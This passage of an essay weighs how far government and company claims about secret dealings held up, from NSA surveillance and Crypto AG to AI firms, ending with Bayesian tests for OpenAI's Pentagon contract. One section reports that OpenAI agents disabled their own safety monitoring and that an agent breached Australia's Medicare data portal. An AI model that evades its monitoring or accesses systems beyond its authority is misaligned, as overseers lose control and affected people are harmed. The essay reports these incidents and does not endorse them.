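Alexander's main example was Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The board found that the NSA had first noticed Zazi through emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, and that the FBI had then identified him with an ordinary demand for records. The bulk phone records only corroborated what investigators already knew about an accomplice. The NSA had intercepted the emails under Section 702, so the example did support that programme. In July 2014 the board reported that Section 702 had been valuable, and that investigators had first learned of a terrorist or plot through it in about 30 cases. Because the two programmes were defended together, it was difficult to see that the claim about 54 plots was badly inflated for the bulk phone records and partly right for Section 702.

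Tenet had made a similar claim about interrogation in 2007, saying he knew that the CIA's programme had saved lives and disrupted plots. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence spent more than five years reviewing the programme. The review drew on 6.2 million pages of CIA files, according to Calabresi (2014). The *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program*, released in December 2014, compared 20 of the successes that the agency had cited most often with its internal records and found every claim wrong in some fundamental respect. In some cases the CIA already had the information from another source, and in others the detainee had given it before the harsh treatment began. According to PBS's *The CIA Torture Report*, the rejected claims included the agency's account of how it found Osama bin Laden.

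Republican members of the committee published a dissent, and the CIA disputed much of the report. According to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014), the dissenters said that John Brennan, who became the agency's director in 2013, had earlier called the study "not objective" and a "prosecutor's brief". The investigators also hadn't interviewed the officers involved. The committee still has a strong case that the CIA's public stories didn't match its own cables, because documents can settle that question. The objections matter more when the question is whether gentler questioning would have produced the same information from the same people, which documents can't show. Tenet had been certain about this, but after the report came out Brennan called it "unknowable".

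To know whether a programme worked, one has to know what would have happened without it. Agencies tend to skip this step, which is easy to do when they run the programme, pick the examples and decide what counts as a contribution. An official who says that secret testing has kept dangerous AI models off the market is also making a claim about what would have happened without the testing.

### Claims that held

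On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Soviet diplomats denied it. Three days later the American ambassador showed aerial photographs to the UN Security Council, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Former Soviet officials later revealed that the American government had understated the danger. More than 40,000 Soviet troops were on the island, about four times the American estimate, and short-range nuclear weapons had already arrived.

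The same administration lied about how the crisis ended. Kennedy had privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Congress in February 1963 that there had been no deal. Kennedy's former speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, publicly confirmed the trade in 1989. Anyone in 1963 who judged both claims by their general trust in the Kennedy administration would have been wrong about either the missiles or the deal.

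Evidence to support official warnings about Soviet spies took much longer to emerge. In the late 1940s and the 1950s, American officials said that Moscow had recruited agents inside the government, and many people thought the officials were exaggerating or inventing the threat. Army codebreakers had been working on Soviet intelligence telegrams since 1943, in a project later called Venona, and eventually read about 3,000 of them at least in part. The NSA began to publish them only in 1995. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr used these and other records to count 349 Americans and US residents with covert ties to Soviet intelligence. The government had executed Julius Rosenberg and his wife Ethel for espionage in 1953. The telegrams strengthened the case against Julius more than the case against Ethel. They gave little support to most of Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations.

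American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine proved correct within three months. In early December 2021 US officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. Moscow denied it, and Ukraine's own leaders played down the danger. On 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and Russian troops crossed the border on 24 February. The Americans were much less accurate about how the invasion would go. General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, reportedly told lawmakers that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours.

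The claims about Cuba and Ukraine concerned physical things that other governments could look for, so anyone who had invented them would soon have been caught. A claim that a contract contains a particular sentence is just as concrete, but a false one is less likely to be caught, because only the two parties can look at the contract and both may prefer the same public account of it.

### Iraq's weapons

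A concrete claim can still be false. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN in February 2003, and the United States invaded the next month. In autumn 2004 the American team that searched the country reported finding no stockpiles.

Most of the evidence points to a sincere mistake about the weapons themselves. American troops went into Iraq with chemical protection suits. French and German intelligence also suspected that Iraq had such weapons, although both governments opposed the war. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong", but it found no sign that political pressure had changed their judgments. But officials made the evidence sound firmer than it was. The public version of the 2002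 assessment dropped phrases such as "we judge" and gave less space to dissent, including from government engineers who thought some aluminium tubes were for rockets, not for enriching uranium.

Powell believed what he said about Iraq's weapons, but he was wrong. An observer who judged only whether he was lying would probably have made the same mistake. Asking how the intelligence agencies knew would have been more useful. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, whom American analysts hadn't questioned directly. By March 2003, UN inspectors had carried out about 700 inspections without finding an active weapons programme. A company or an official can also be sincerely wrong about a secret agreement. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan, for example, may have believed her mistaken reply about commercial data.

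### Why a simple count misleads

| Claim | Made | Tested | How far it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the B-29 report would harm security | 1950 | 2000 | At most for a few details |
| Publishing the Pentagon Papers would do irreparable harm | 1971 | 1971–1989 | Very little, with a few arguable items |
| The NSA doesn't collect data on millions of Americans | March 2013 | June 2013 | False |
| Surveillance stopped 54 plots | June 2013 | October 2013–July 2014 | Partly for Section 702, hardly at all for phone records |
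| CIA interrogation saved lives | 2007 | 2014 | CIA records didn't support the main examples; disputed |
| Iraq had banned weapons | 2002–2003 | 2004 | False, but sincerely believed |
| Soviet missiles were in Cuba | October 1962 | October 1962 | True |
| Moscow had agents in the US government | 1940s–1950s | 1995 | Largely true |
| Russia was about to invade Ukraine | December 2021 | February 2022 | True |

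Only three of these nine claims held up well. The cases are famous ones rather than a random sample, so they don't show how often officials are right about secret matters in general.

These cases are unrepresentative partly because people sue, leak and investigate when they think something is wrong, so assurances that seem true rarely get the same scrutiny. Snowden copied files about programmes he considered abuses. The Senate committee began looking into the CIA's interrogations after learning that the agency had destroyed videotapes of them, and its investigation took five years and covered 6.2 million pages.

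A true claim can also stay unproved because the proof is secret. Moscow knew about the Venona codebreaking by 1949, partly through Kim Philby, its agent in British intelligence. The American public did not see the evidence until 1995, although it would have supported the US government's claims about Soviet spying.

These effects can be large. Suppose officials make 100 claims and 80 are true. If the documents eventually come out for half of the false claims but only a tenth of the true ones, the public will see ten false claims and eight true ones. Someone who counted them would conclude that officials are right 44% of the time, when the real figure is 80%. In general:

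odds of truth among tested claims = odds among all claims × (disclosure rate for true claims ÷ disclosure rate for false claims)

In the example, odds of 4 to 1 shrink to 4 to 5. We can't simply correct the count, because nobody knows the real disclosure rates.

Some selection favours the government. Officials can release evidence early when it proves them right, as they did with the photographs of Cuba, and they can withhold or destroy evidence that would embarrass them. The CIA destroyed 92 interrogation tapes in 2005, and investigators had to rely on written records. A false claim that leaves no documents will never appear in a table like this one. On balance, the naive count probably makes officials look less truthful than they are, because true routine claims attract little attention.

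That correction applies less to claims of harm. *Secrecy's End* (Hathaway, 2021) cites estimates that between 50% and 90% of classified material is not properly labelled. That range is too wide to be a measurement, and it came from a congressman opening a hearing on excessive secrecy. Firmer evidence comes from the panel of officials that hears appeals when agencies refuse to declassify a document. The panel has released more text from most of the documents it has reviewed. This sample isn't random either, because people choose which refusals to appeal. But the panel's members come from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments that keep secrets themselves, so they have little reason to release secrets carelessly.

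## How company claims about secret dealings fared

Officials can sometimes declassify a document to defend themselves, but a company that works with an intelligence agency usually can't. Its spokespeople may refuse to comment, make true statements that don't reveal the secret, or lie. The closest precedents for OpenAI's statements about the Pentagon come from internet, telephone and encryption companies whose dealings with the NSA or the CIA later became at least partly public.

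### Google and "direct access"

On 6 June 2013 *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* published slides, leaked by Snowden, about an NSA programme called PRISM. The papers reported that the agency was collecting data directly from the servers of nine internet companies. Google's chief executive and top lawyer denied this the next day in *What the ...?* (Page and Drummond, 2013). They wrote that the government had no "direct access" or "back door" to Google's data centres, that they had first heard of PRISM the day before, and that reports of "open-ended access" to users' data were false.

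Official descriptions later supported most of this wording. A government fact sheet, reprinted in Lawfare's *DNI Statement on "Facts on the Collection of Intelligence"* (2013), described PRISM as an internal government computer system. It said the government did not take data from companies' servers unilaterally, but obtained it with each company's knowledge under a written directive. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014), the FBI, acting for the NSA, sends a company a "selector", such as the email address of a foreigner abroad, and the company must hand over the messages sent to or from it.

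The programme was still very large. The government estimated that it targeted 89,138 people under Section 702 in 2013. The secret court that oversees this surveillance approved the rules for choosing targets but did not review each choice. The companies also knew they were supplying data, as the NSA's top lawyer, Rajesh De, confirms in a transcript in The Next Web's *Technology companies knew about data collection, NSA general counsel says* (2014). He adds that PRISM was only an internal government term. *The Guardian* at first reported that De had contradicted the companies, then withdrew the claim in a correction that a reader quoted on OSNews (2014).

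The newspaper was right to withdraw it, because a company could answer PRISM orders every day without hearing the programme's name. Google's denial was literally true on its main points but misleading as a whole, since many people who read it would have concluded that Google had no part in the programme. Google had some excuse, because secrecy rules stopped it from describing any directives it had received. The letter did say that Google gave user data to governments in accordance with the law, and within days the company asked for permission to publish how many secret requests it got.

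Google was also partly wrong about NSA access that it couldn't see. In October 2013 *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped the private cables between Google's and Yahoo's overseas data centres. The taps let the NSA reach much of the data without asking Google, whose executives were furious when they found out.

### Yahoo's secret court case

In response to the PRISM stories, Yahoo said truthfully that it fought requests it considered unlawful. Nobody outside could check this in June 2013, and any company might have said the same. A U.S. Department of Justice summary, released in September 2014 with papers from Yahoo's court case, confirms that Yahoo refused to obey surveillance directives issued under a 2007 law, the predecessor of Section 702. Yahoo argued that the directives violated its customers' constitutional rights. The secret court ordered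 it to comply in April 2008, and an appeal court upheld the order that August.

The appeal court published a redacted opinion in January 2009, but Yahoo's name stayed hidden until 2013, according to The Intercept (2014). Yahoo's lawyers wrote in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014) that when Yahoo asked to delay compliance during its appeal, the government sought fines of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. The fines would have totaled more than $25 million in the first month and more than $400 million in the second. The lawyers were originally told they would have to wait 25 years before telling anyone about the case.

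This record didn't guarantee that Yahoo would resist the next order. Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (October 2016) cited two former employees and a third person who said that Yahoo had complied with a classified directive by building software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for information US intelligence wanted. Yahoo called the story "misleading" and said that the scanning "does not exist on our systems", according to Agence France-Presse. The present tense leaves open whether it had existed a year earlier, and Yahoo didn't specify what the story got wrong. Outsiders can't settle the details without the directive, but an innocent company could have said that it had never scanned its customers' mail this way. Yahoo had also changed its chief executive several times since 2008, which is one reason to give an old record less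 weight.

### AT&T's two answers

In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that telephone companies had given the NSA records of Americans' calls. When a Rhode Island regulator asked AT&T about it, the company's lawyer, Gruber (2006), replied by letter and would neither confirm nor deny that AT&T had taken part. Gruber wrote only that any cooperation with intelligence agencies occurred "strictly in accordance with law". The letter also pointed out that disclosing such information could be a federal felony. The day before the letter, the US government had sued New Jersey's attorney general to block a demand for the same information.

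Nine years later, reporters from *The New York Times* and ProPublica reviewed NSA files from 2003 to 2013. Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported in *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's 'Extreme Willingness to Help'* that the files described the NSA's relationship with AT&T as "highly collaborative". AT&T had installed surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its internet hubs. In 2011 it began handing over 1.1 billion records of domestic mobile calls a day.

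The files used the code name Fairview, so the reporters had to work out which company it referred to. They found, for example, that a Fairview cable damaged by the 2011 earthquake in Japan had the same repair date as a Japanese-American cable that AT&T operated. Several former intelligence officials confirmed that Fairview referred to AT&T.

AT&T spokesman Brad Burns told the reporters that "we do not voluntarily provide information to any investigating authorities" unless someone's life is in danger. But intelligence officials told them that telephone companies had voluntarily handed over emails between foreigners, because domestic wiretapping laws didn't cover such messages. If the officials were right, Burns's statement was false about the previous decade. One could defend it only by stressing the present tense or by arguing that the NSA is not an "investigating authority".

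The 2006 answer is harder to judge. The refusal to confirm or deny misled nobody, but the assurance about legality remains unproved, because Congress granted the companies immunity in 2008 and the customers' lawsuit ended before a court could decide whether the cooperation had been lawful.

### RSA's $10 million contract

RSA sold encryption software to other companies. Such software makes its keys from random numbers, and someone who can predict those numbers can read the messages. One formula for generating them, Dual_EC_DRBG, relies on fixed constants. Whoever chose the constants could have kept a matching secret that let them predict later numbers.

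The NSA had promoted this formula. In December 2013, *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) reported that the agency had paid RSA $10 million to make the formula the default in BSafe, a widely used product. The payment was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. Menn relied on two people familiar with the contract, which neither the NSA nor RSA published.

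RSA "categorically" denied having entered into a secret contract to use a "known flawed" generator. It also said it had never signed any contract "with the intention of weakening" its products. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, reproduced the denial on its blog and pointed out that RSA had denied knowing about the flaw and intending harm, but had not denied taking the money or agreeing to make the generator the default.

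That narrower denial was probably true when RSA signed. Several current and former employees told Menn that government officials had misled the company by presenting the formula as an advance. But in 2007 researchers showed publicly that the formula could hide a back door, and RSA kept it as the default for another six years. The company said it had relied on NIST, the standards agency, to settle the matter, but NIST had approved the formula as one of several options and never told anyone to make it the default. The denial also didn't address RSA customers' main question, which was whether NSA money had influenced the product they bought.

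### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970 and had it sell machines they could break to many of those governments. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. He returned suspicious of the company and said so publicly. Crypto AG denied that it rigged its machines and sued him.

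The denials were false, although most of the company's staff didn't know it. Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but didn't disprove the denials, and had to stop without finding out who owned it. The country's foreign intelligence service had known who the owners were since the autumn of 1993, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates the findings of a parliamentary committee. Inside the service, only its successive heads and at most two other employees knew, and they didn't tell the minister responsible for them. The committee received several briefings on the police investigation in 1994, but the intelligence service told it nothing.

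The news in 1995 that the police had closed their inquiry was almost no evidence that Crypto AG was telling the truth. Police who couldn't trace the company's owners would have closed the case whether or not one of them was the CIA, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

In February 2020, two years after the company went out of business, *The Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed who had owned it, using an internal CIA history of the operation. The Swiss committee confirmed that the history was genuine, despite small mistakes about Switzerland. Between 2011 and 2014, Swiss intelligence had destroyed some of its correspondence with foreign services, against its own rules.

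### A commercial comparison

Companies can keep a damaging secret for decades without classification law. On 4 January 1954, American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration" in their business, said they believed their products were not harmful, and promised to pay for research into smoking and health.

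The tobacco companies' internal files came out in the 1990s, first through a leak and then through lawsuits. They showed that a chemist at R.J. Reynolds had reviewed the research in February 1953, eleven months before the statement, and found that it linked heavy smoking to lung cancer. The industry kept the promise that was easiest to verify, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on research. But its lawyers influenced which projects got money, and executives continued to tell the public that the science was unsettled. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had defrauded the public for half a century.

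### AI companies on their own conduct

AI companies' military work is too recent for many documents about it to have become public. Their claims about unclassified matters have been tested sooner, because employees and customers had the evidence and could share it legally, or risked lighter penalties than for leaking classified material.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it, but said, "I did not know this was happening". Days later Vox published company documents from April 2023 that bore Altman's signature and gave OpenAI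 broad powers to cancel equity or block its sale.

Altman's signature makes his claim of ignorance much less believable, but it doesn't prove that he lied, because a chief executive may sign papers without reading them. Nobody has produced a case in which OpenAI took equity back, so that part of the reply has held up. The company dropped the provision and released former employees from their promises within about a week of the first story.

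Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed within days that some agreements contained such terms. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company wouldn't enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

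Microsoft made a false statement that June. A former OpenAI employee had told *The New York Times* that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft's spokesman said the tests had not used the model. After the article appeared, Microsoft checked again and conceded that the tests had used it and that the board had not approved them beforehand. The first answer may have been an honest error by a press office that didn't know what the company's engineers had done, but it would still have misled outsiders who relied on it.

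Companies also have a mixed record of keeping promises about future conduct. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling very capable AI. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen sources, that the research team had never received close to that much. Google had promised governments that it would report on the risks of major new models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. Google said the early release was experimental. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework and published one in August.

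Companies kept other promises. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government test models before release, and by December the American and British testing institutes had published joint reports on one model from each company. Anthropic had also promised stricter security for any model that might substantially help someone make biological weapons. It applied those measures to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had established that the model was capable enough to need them.

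Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) attempted a more systematic count in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies had made eight commitments, including ones on outside testing, security and research on social risks. The researchers used a detailed rubric based on these commitments to grade each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average score for protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

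These scores measure disclosure, so they don't show how likely a company is to keep its word. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and one with a good publications team could score well on practices it follows only loosely. The low scores on security are the least surprising, because publishing some details would help a thief. But a company can reveal that an outside firm audited its defences without describing them.

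### How quickly AI companies disclosed failures

Companies have sometimes disclosed problems quickly. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. About a day later the company said that someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish those instructions from then on, and did. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It withdrew the update within four days and published two explanations in the following week.

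OpenAI's record in 2026 is harder to characterise. According to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, the company had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring, and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). Companies gain little from inventing such stories, so outsiders can mostly believe that the events happened.

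The delays are more troubling. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later disclosed the breach, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Anyone who concluded from the public record in August that OpenAI's agents had not breached government systems would have been wrong.

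### Different corrections for lies and narrow truths

An observer can allow for outright lying by lowering the probability that a company's statement is true. A closer reading wouldn't have helped with Crypto AG, because the company also denied the plain version of the charge. Only documents or people with inside knowledge could have exposed the lie.

A different correction is needed when a statement may be true only in a narrow sense. The observer can keep trusting its literal wording, but should estimate separately how likely the broader claim is. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a carefully worded denial is literally true, and thinks that half of literally true denials of this kind are also true in the sense most people understand. The broader claim then has a 45% probability. Someone who called Google or RSA a liar over its statement would have made the opposite mistake, and might have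 dismissed useful facts, such as that the NSA had to go through Google's staff to use PRISM.

These cases also suggest when to expect a false denial and when to expect careful wording. Crypto AG and the cigarette makers had built their businesses on the fact they were denying, so an honest answer could have ruined them. Google, Yahoo and RSA could survive an embarrassing admission, and they mostly chose words they could defend later. A false statement would have exposed them to lawsuits from customers and shareholders, and too many employees knew the facts. The pattern is only a starting point, because it comes from a few famous cases with the same selection problem as the government ones.

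OpenAI is closer to the second group. Admitting that its Pentagon contract is weaker than advertised would embarrass the company but not ruin it. The wording it has quoted from the contract is therefore probably genuine, and the larger risk is that its summaries sound broader than the clauses behind them, as its weapons red line already does. A reporter can test for this by asking the company a yes-or-no question about the broad version, such as whether its filters may block a lawful request that crosses a red line. If OpenAI answers with a narrower sentence, observers should consider the broad claim less likely and the narrow one as likely as before.

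## How much a speaker's motive should count

Almost everyone who has described OpenAI's Pentagon contract benefits from being believed. OpenAI wants customers and staff to trust it. Brad Carson, who found gaps in the contract's wording, co-founded a group partly funded by a rival company. How much these motives should count depends partly on why a listener should believe any speaker at all.

### Trust as earned or as the default

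The 18th-century philosopher David Hume held that we should trust witnesses only because experience has shown that reports like theirs tend to match the facts. He still valued testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes him as saying that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful" than reasoning from testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Hume's modern followers require the hearer to have positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the speaker reliable, and to have no good evidence that the statement is false.

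The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued that this standard is impossible to meet, because most of what we know about other people's reliability also came from other people. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, he concluded that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, much like perception or memory. A hearer may therefore believe a speaker by default, until something undermines that trust. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gives the example of sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You can reasonably believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

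When a contract is secret, the speaker may be able to read it while the hearer can't. On Coady's view, that access gives the hearer no reason to withdraw trust and removes one common reason for doubt. On Hume's view, access isn't enough, because the hearer also needs to know how often such speakers have been right, and secrecy hides most of the results. The two views lead to similar conclusions about a speaker with a bad record, such as an intelligence chief who has given Congress a false answer. They differ most over a company with no record that is describing its first classified contract. Neither view settles what to do when two informed speakers contradict each other, since the hearer can't believe both.

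### Goldman's five tests

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree, and secrecy weakens four of them. The five are the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each side, what third parties say about their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson who can't follow the arguments may still notice which expert answers every objection, but this is a misleading sign when the law stops one side from answering. Senator Wyden knew that James Clapper's public answer about the NSA was false but couldn't say so, which made Clapper look like the winner of the exchange.

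Counting supporters is also risky. Goldman showed that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if that expert is as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. He called such an expert a "non-discriminating reflector". A thousand employees who repeat their chief executive's description of a contract they haven't read provide no more evidence than the chief executive alone. Most of Crypto AG's staff, for example, sincerely believed the company's false denials.

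Credentials can show that someone is able to understand a contract, but not that they have read it. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may later be easy for anyone to check. For example, if an astronomer predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Claims about secret agreements have no set date when people can check them, and the B-29 accident report took fifty years to come out.

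Interests are the easiest of the five to look up, since a company's customers and investors are often public. They can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the analyses with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Biased judgment may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have chosen to fund studies of their most promising drugs. Still, the gap is large enough that a reader should want to know who paid.

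A company spokesperson is more like an eyewitness, whose main advantage is having been there, than an expert. Goldman suggests checking whether a witness was at the scene. A reporter can do the same by asking whether the spokesperson has personally read the signed contract and its amendments. Microsoft's spokesman, who wrongly denied that the company had tested GPT-4 in India, might have answered more cautiously if asked a question like that.

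### Sincere bias

People who stand to gain from a claim often come to believe it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues called this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) and argued that professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

Lawsuits are a good place to study how motive affects judgment, because both sides can read the same file. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a road accident and a $100,000 claim. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, both predicted what a real judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. In the ordinary version, plaintiffs' predictions were on average $21,783 higher than defendants', and 35% of pairs failed to settle. When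 students were first asked to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell to $4,676 and only 4% failed to settle. Earlier work by the same group had found that telling people about the bias didn't help, because they expected it in their opponent but not in themselves. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) concluded that the bias came from people evaluating the evidence selectively.

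The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated an earlier experiment that compared people who learned their role before reading the file with people who learned it afterwards. Those who learned their role first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a statistical comparison favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

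Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems with no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them and the other half that an outside investor had. The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and the others 21%. The difference is modest, but it came only from a sentence about an imaginary employer.

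In a second experiment, the same researchers put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the value of the company for sale, and earned a bonus if they came close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents put it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. Agents paid a fixed fee weren't significantly less biased than those whose pay depended on the price. A salaried spokesperson with no bonus at stake could be biased in the same way.

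All these experiments asked for a judgment on which reasonable people could differ. Sincere bias is therefore a good explanation for a company's belief that its contract "prevents" mass surveillance, since whether it does depends on how one reads several vague terms. If the company falsely states that the contract contains a particular sentence, bias is a poor explanation, because someone who misquotes a document they have open is either careless or lying.

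### Declaring an interest

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse, according to *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), yet speakers often act as if disclosure solves the problem. In the paper's experiment, 147 students played either advisers, who could examine jars of coins closely, or estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimator was accurate suggested $16.48. Those who earned more when the estimator guessed high suggested $20.16 if their conflict was hidden and $24.16 if it was disclosed. Advisers whose conflict was disclosed may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given a warning, or may have expected estimators to discount their advice.

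Sunita Sah repeated a later version with house prices and again found that advice was more biased after disclosure, but that disclosure had little or no effect on the people receiving the advice. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure can also reduce bias if advisers think clients come first in their setting. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Banker replied that disclosure had worked best in experiments where the hearer could easily identify a lie. Hearers can rarely identify a lie about a classified contract.

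Warning hearers about a speaker's motive may not protect them either. For a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students were told that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Their answers still shifted toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference. It may therefore help to write down an estimate of what a contract probably contains before reading the company's description of it.

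### Who gains from saying what

| Speaker | Gains from saying | Loses from saying |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Our limits are strict and our safeguards work | The customer may do things we said we would forbid |
| Military officials | No company restricts lawful operations | A company can refuse our lawful requests |
| Rival company | The competitor accepted weak terms | The competitor's terms are as good as ours |
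| Campaigners | The danger is serious and needs attention | The contract is better than we feared |
| Journalists | Something important is hidden | Our earlier story was wrong |
| Departing staff | I had good reason to leave | My former employer kept its promises |

Besides money, a speaker's motives can include ideology, peer pressure and the wish to be consistent, which Sandman (2017) lists in writing about how the public should treat experts. A campaigner who has called a company dishonest for years will find it hard to praise its contract, even if no donor would object. Motives can also conflict. Employees who leave an AI company, as some did in protest in 2026, may want to justify their decision but still own shares that would lose value if people believed them.

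OpenAI and the Pentagon have opposite interests in how strict their agreement looks. OpenAI benefits if outsiders think the limits are tight, while Hegseth asked in his January memo for models without such limits. An explicit statement from the Pentagon that OpenAI may block lawful requests would therefore be stronger evidence than the same statement from OpenAI.

### Statements against interest

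People seldom invent facts that hurt them. US courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but federal evidence rules allow some that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. The speaker must also be unavailable to testify.

Suppose a company whose contract lacks a certain ban would admit this 30% of the time, while a company that has the ban would wrongly say it lacked one only 1% of the time. The admission then has a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of no ban. OpenAI's publication of the phrase "all lawful purposes" is such an admission. A company inventing contract language to reassure the public would have chosen something stronger, which is another reason to think the quoted text is genuine.

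That credibility doesn't extend to the rest of the statement. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police had found cocaine in Reginald Harris's car. Harris admitted his own part but said the drugs belonged to Fredel Williamson. The Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker, because people often make a lie more convincing by mixing it with truth. Likewise, OpenAI's awkward quotation about lawful purposes doesn't make its claim to control the safety stack any more likely to be true.

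Readers can also misjudge which interest a speaker is serving. Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI's safety stack might "annoy" the government. The remark seems to go against his interest because it could upset a customer, but many of the staff probably wanted to hear that the company would stand up to the Pentagon. Similarly, a company that warns of its model's dangerous abilities is also advertising how capable the model is, and a company that admits a small failure may be trying to get ahead of a leak about a larger one.

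Even a real sacrifice shows only that the speaker is sincere, and sincere speakers can be wrong. French and German intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq had banned weapons, even though their governments opposed the war and would have preferred the opposite conclusion.

### A motive is not a refutation

If a speaker would make a statement whether or not it was true, that is a good reason to ignore the statement, but not to believe the opposite. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a contract contains a ban, and the company would announce a ban 95% of the time whether or not it existed. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability should stay at 60% after the announcement. An observer who lowers it to 30% is assuming that companies are 3.5 times as likely to announce a ban when there isn't one as when there is. A motive to reassure people doesn't show that, though it could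 be true in an odd case.

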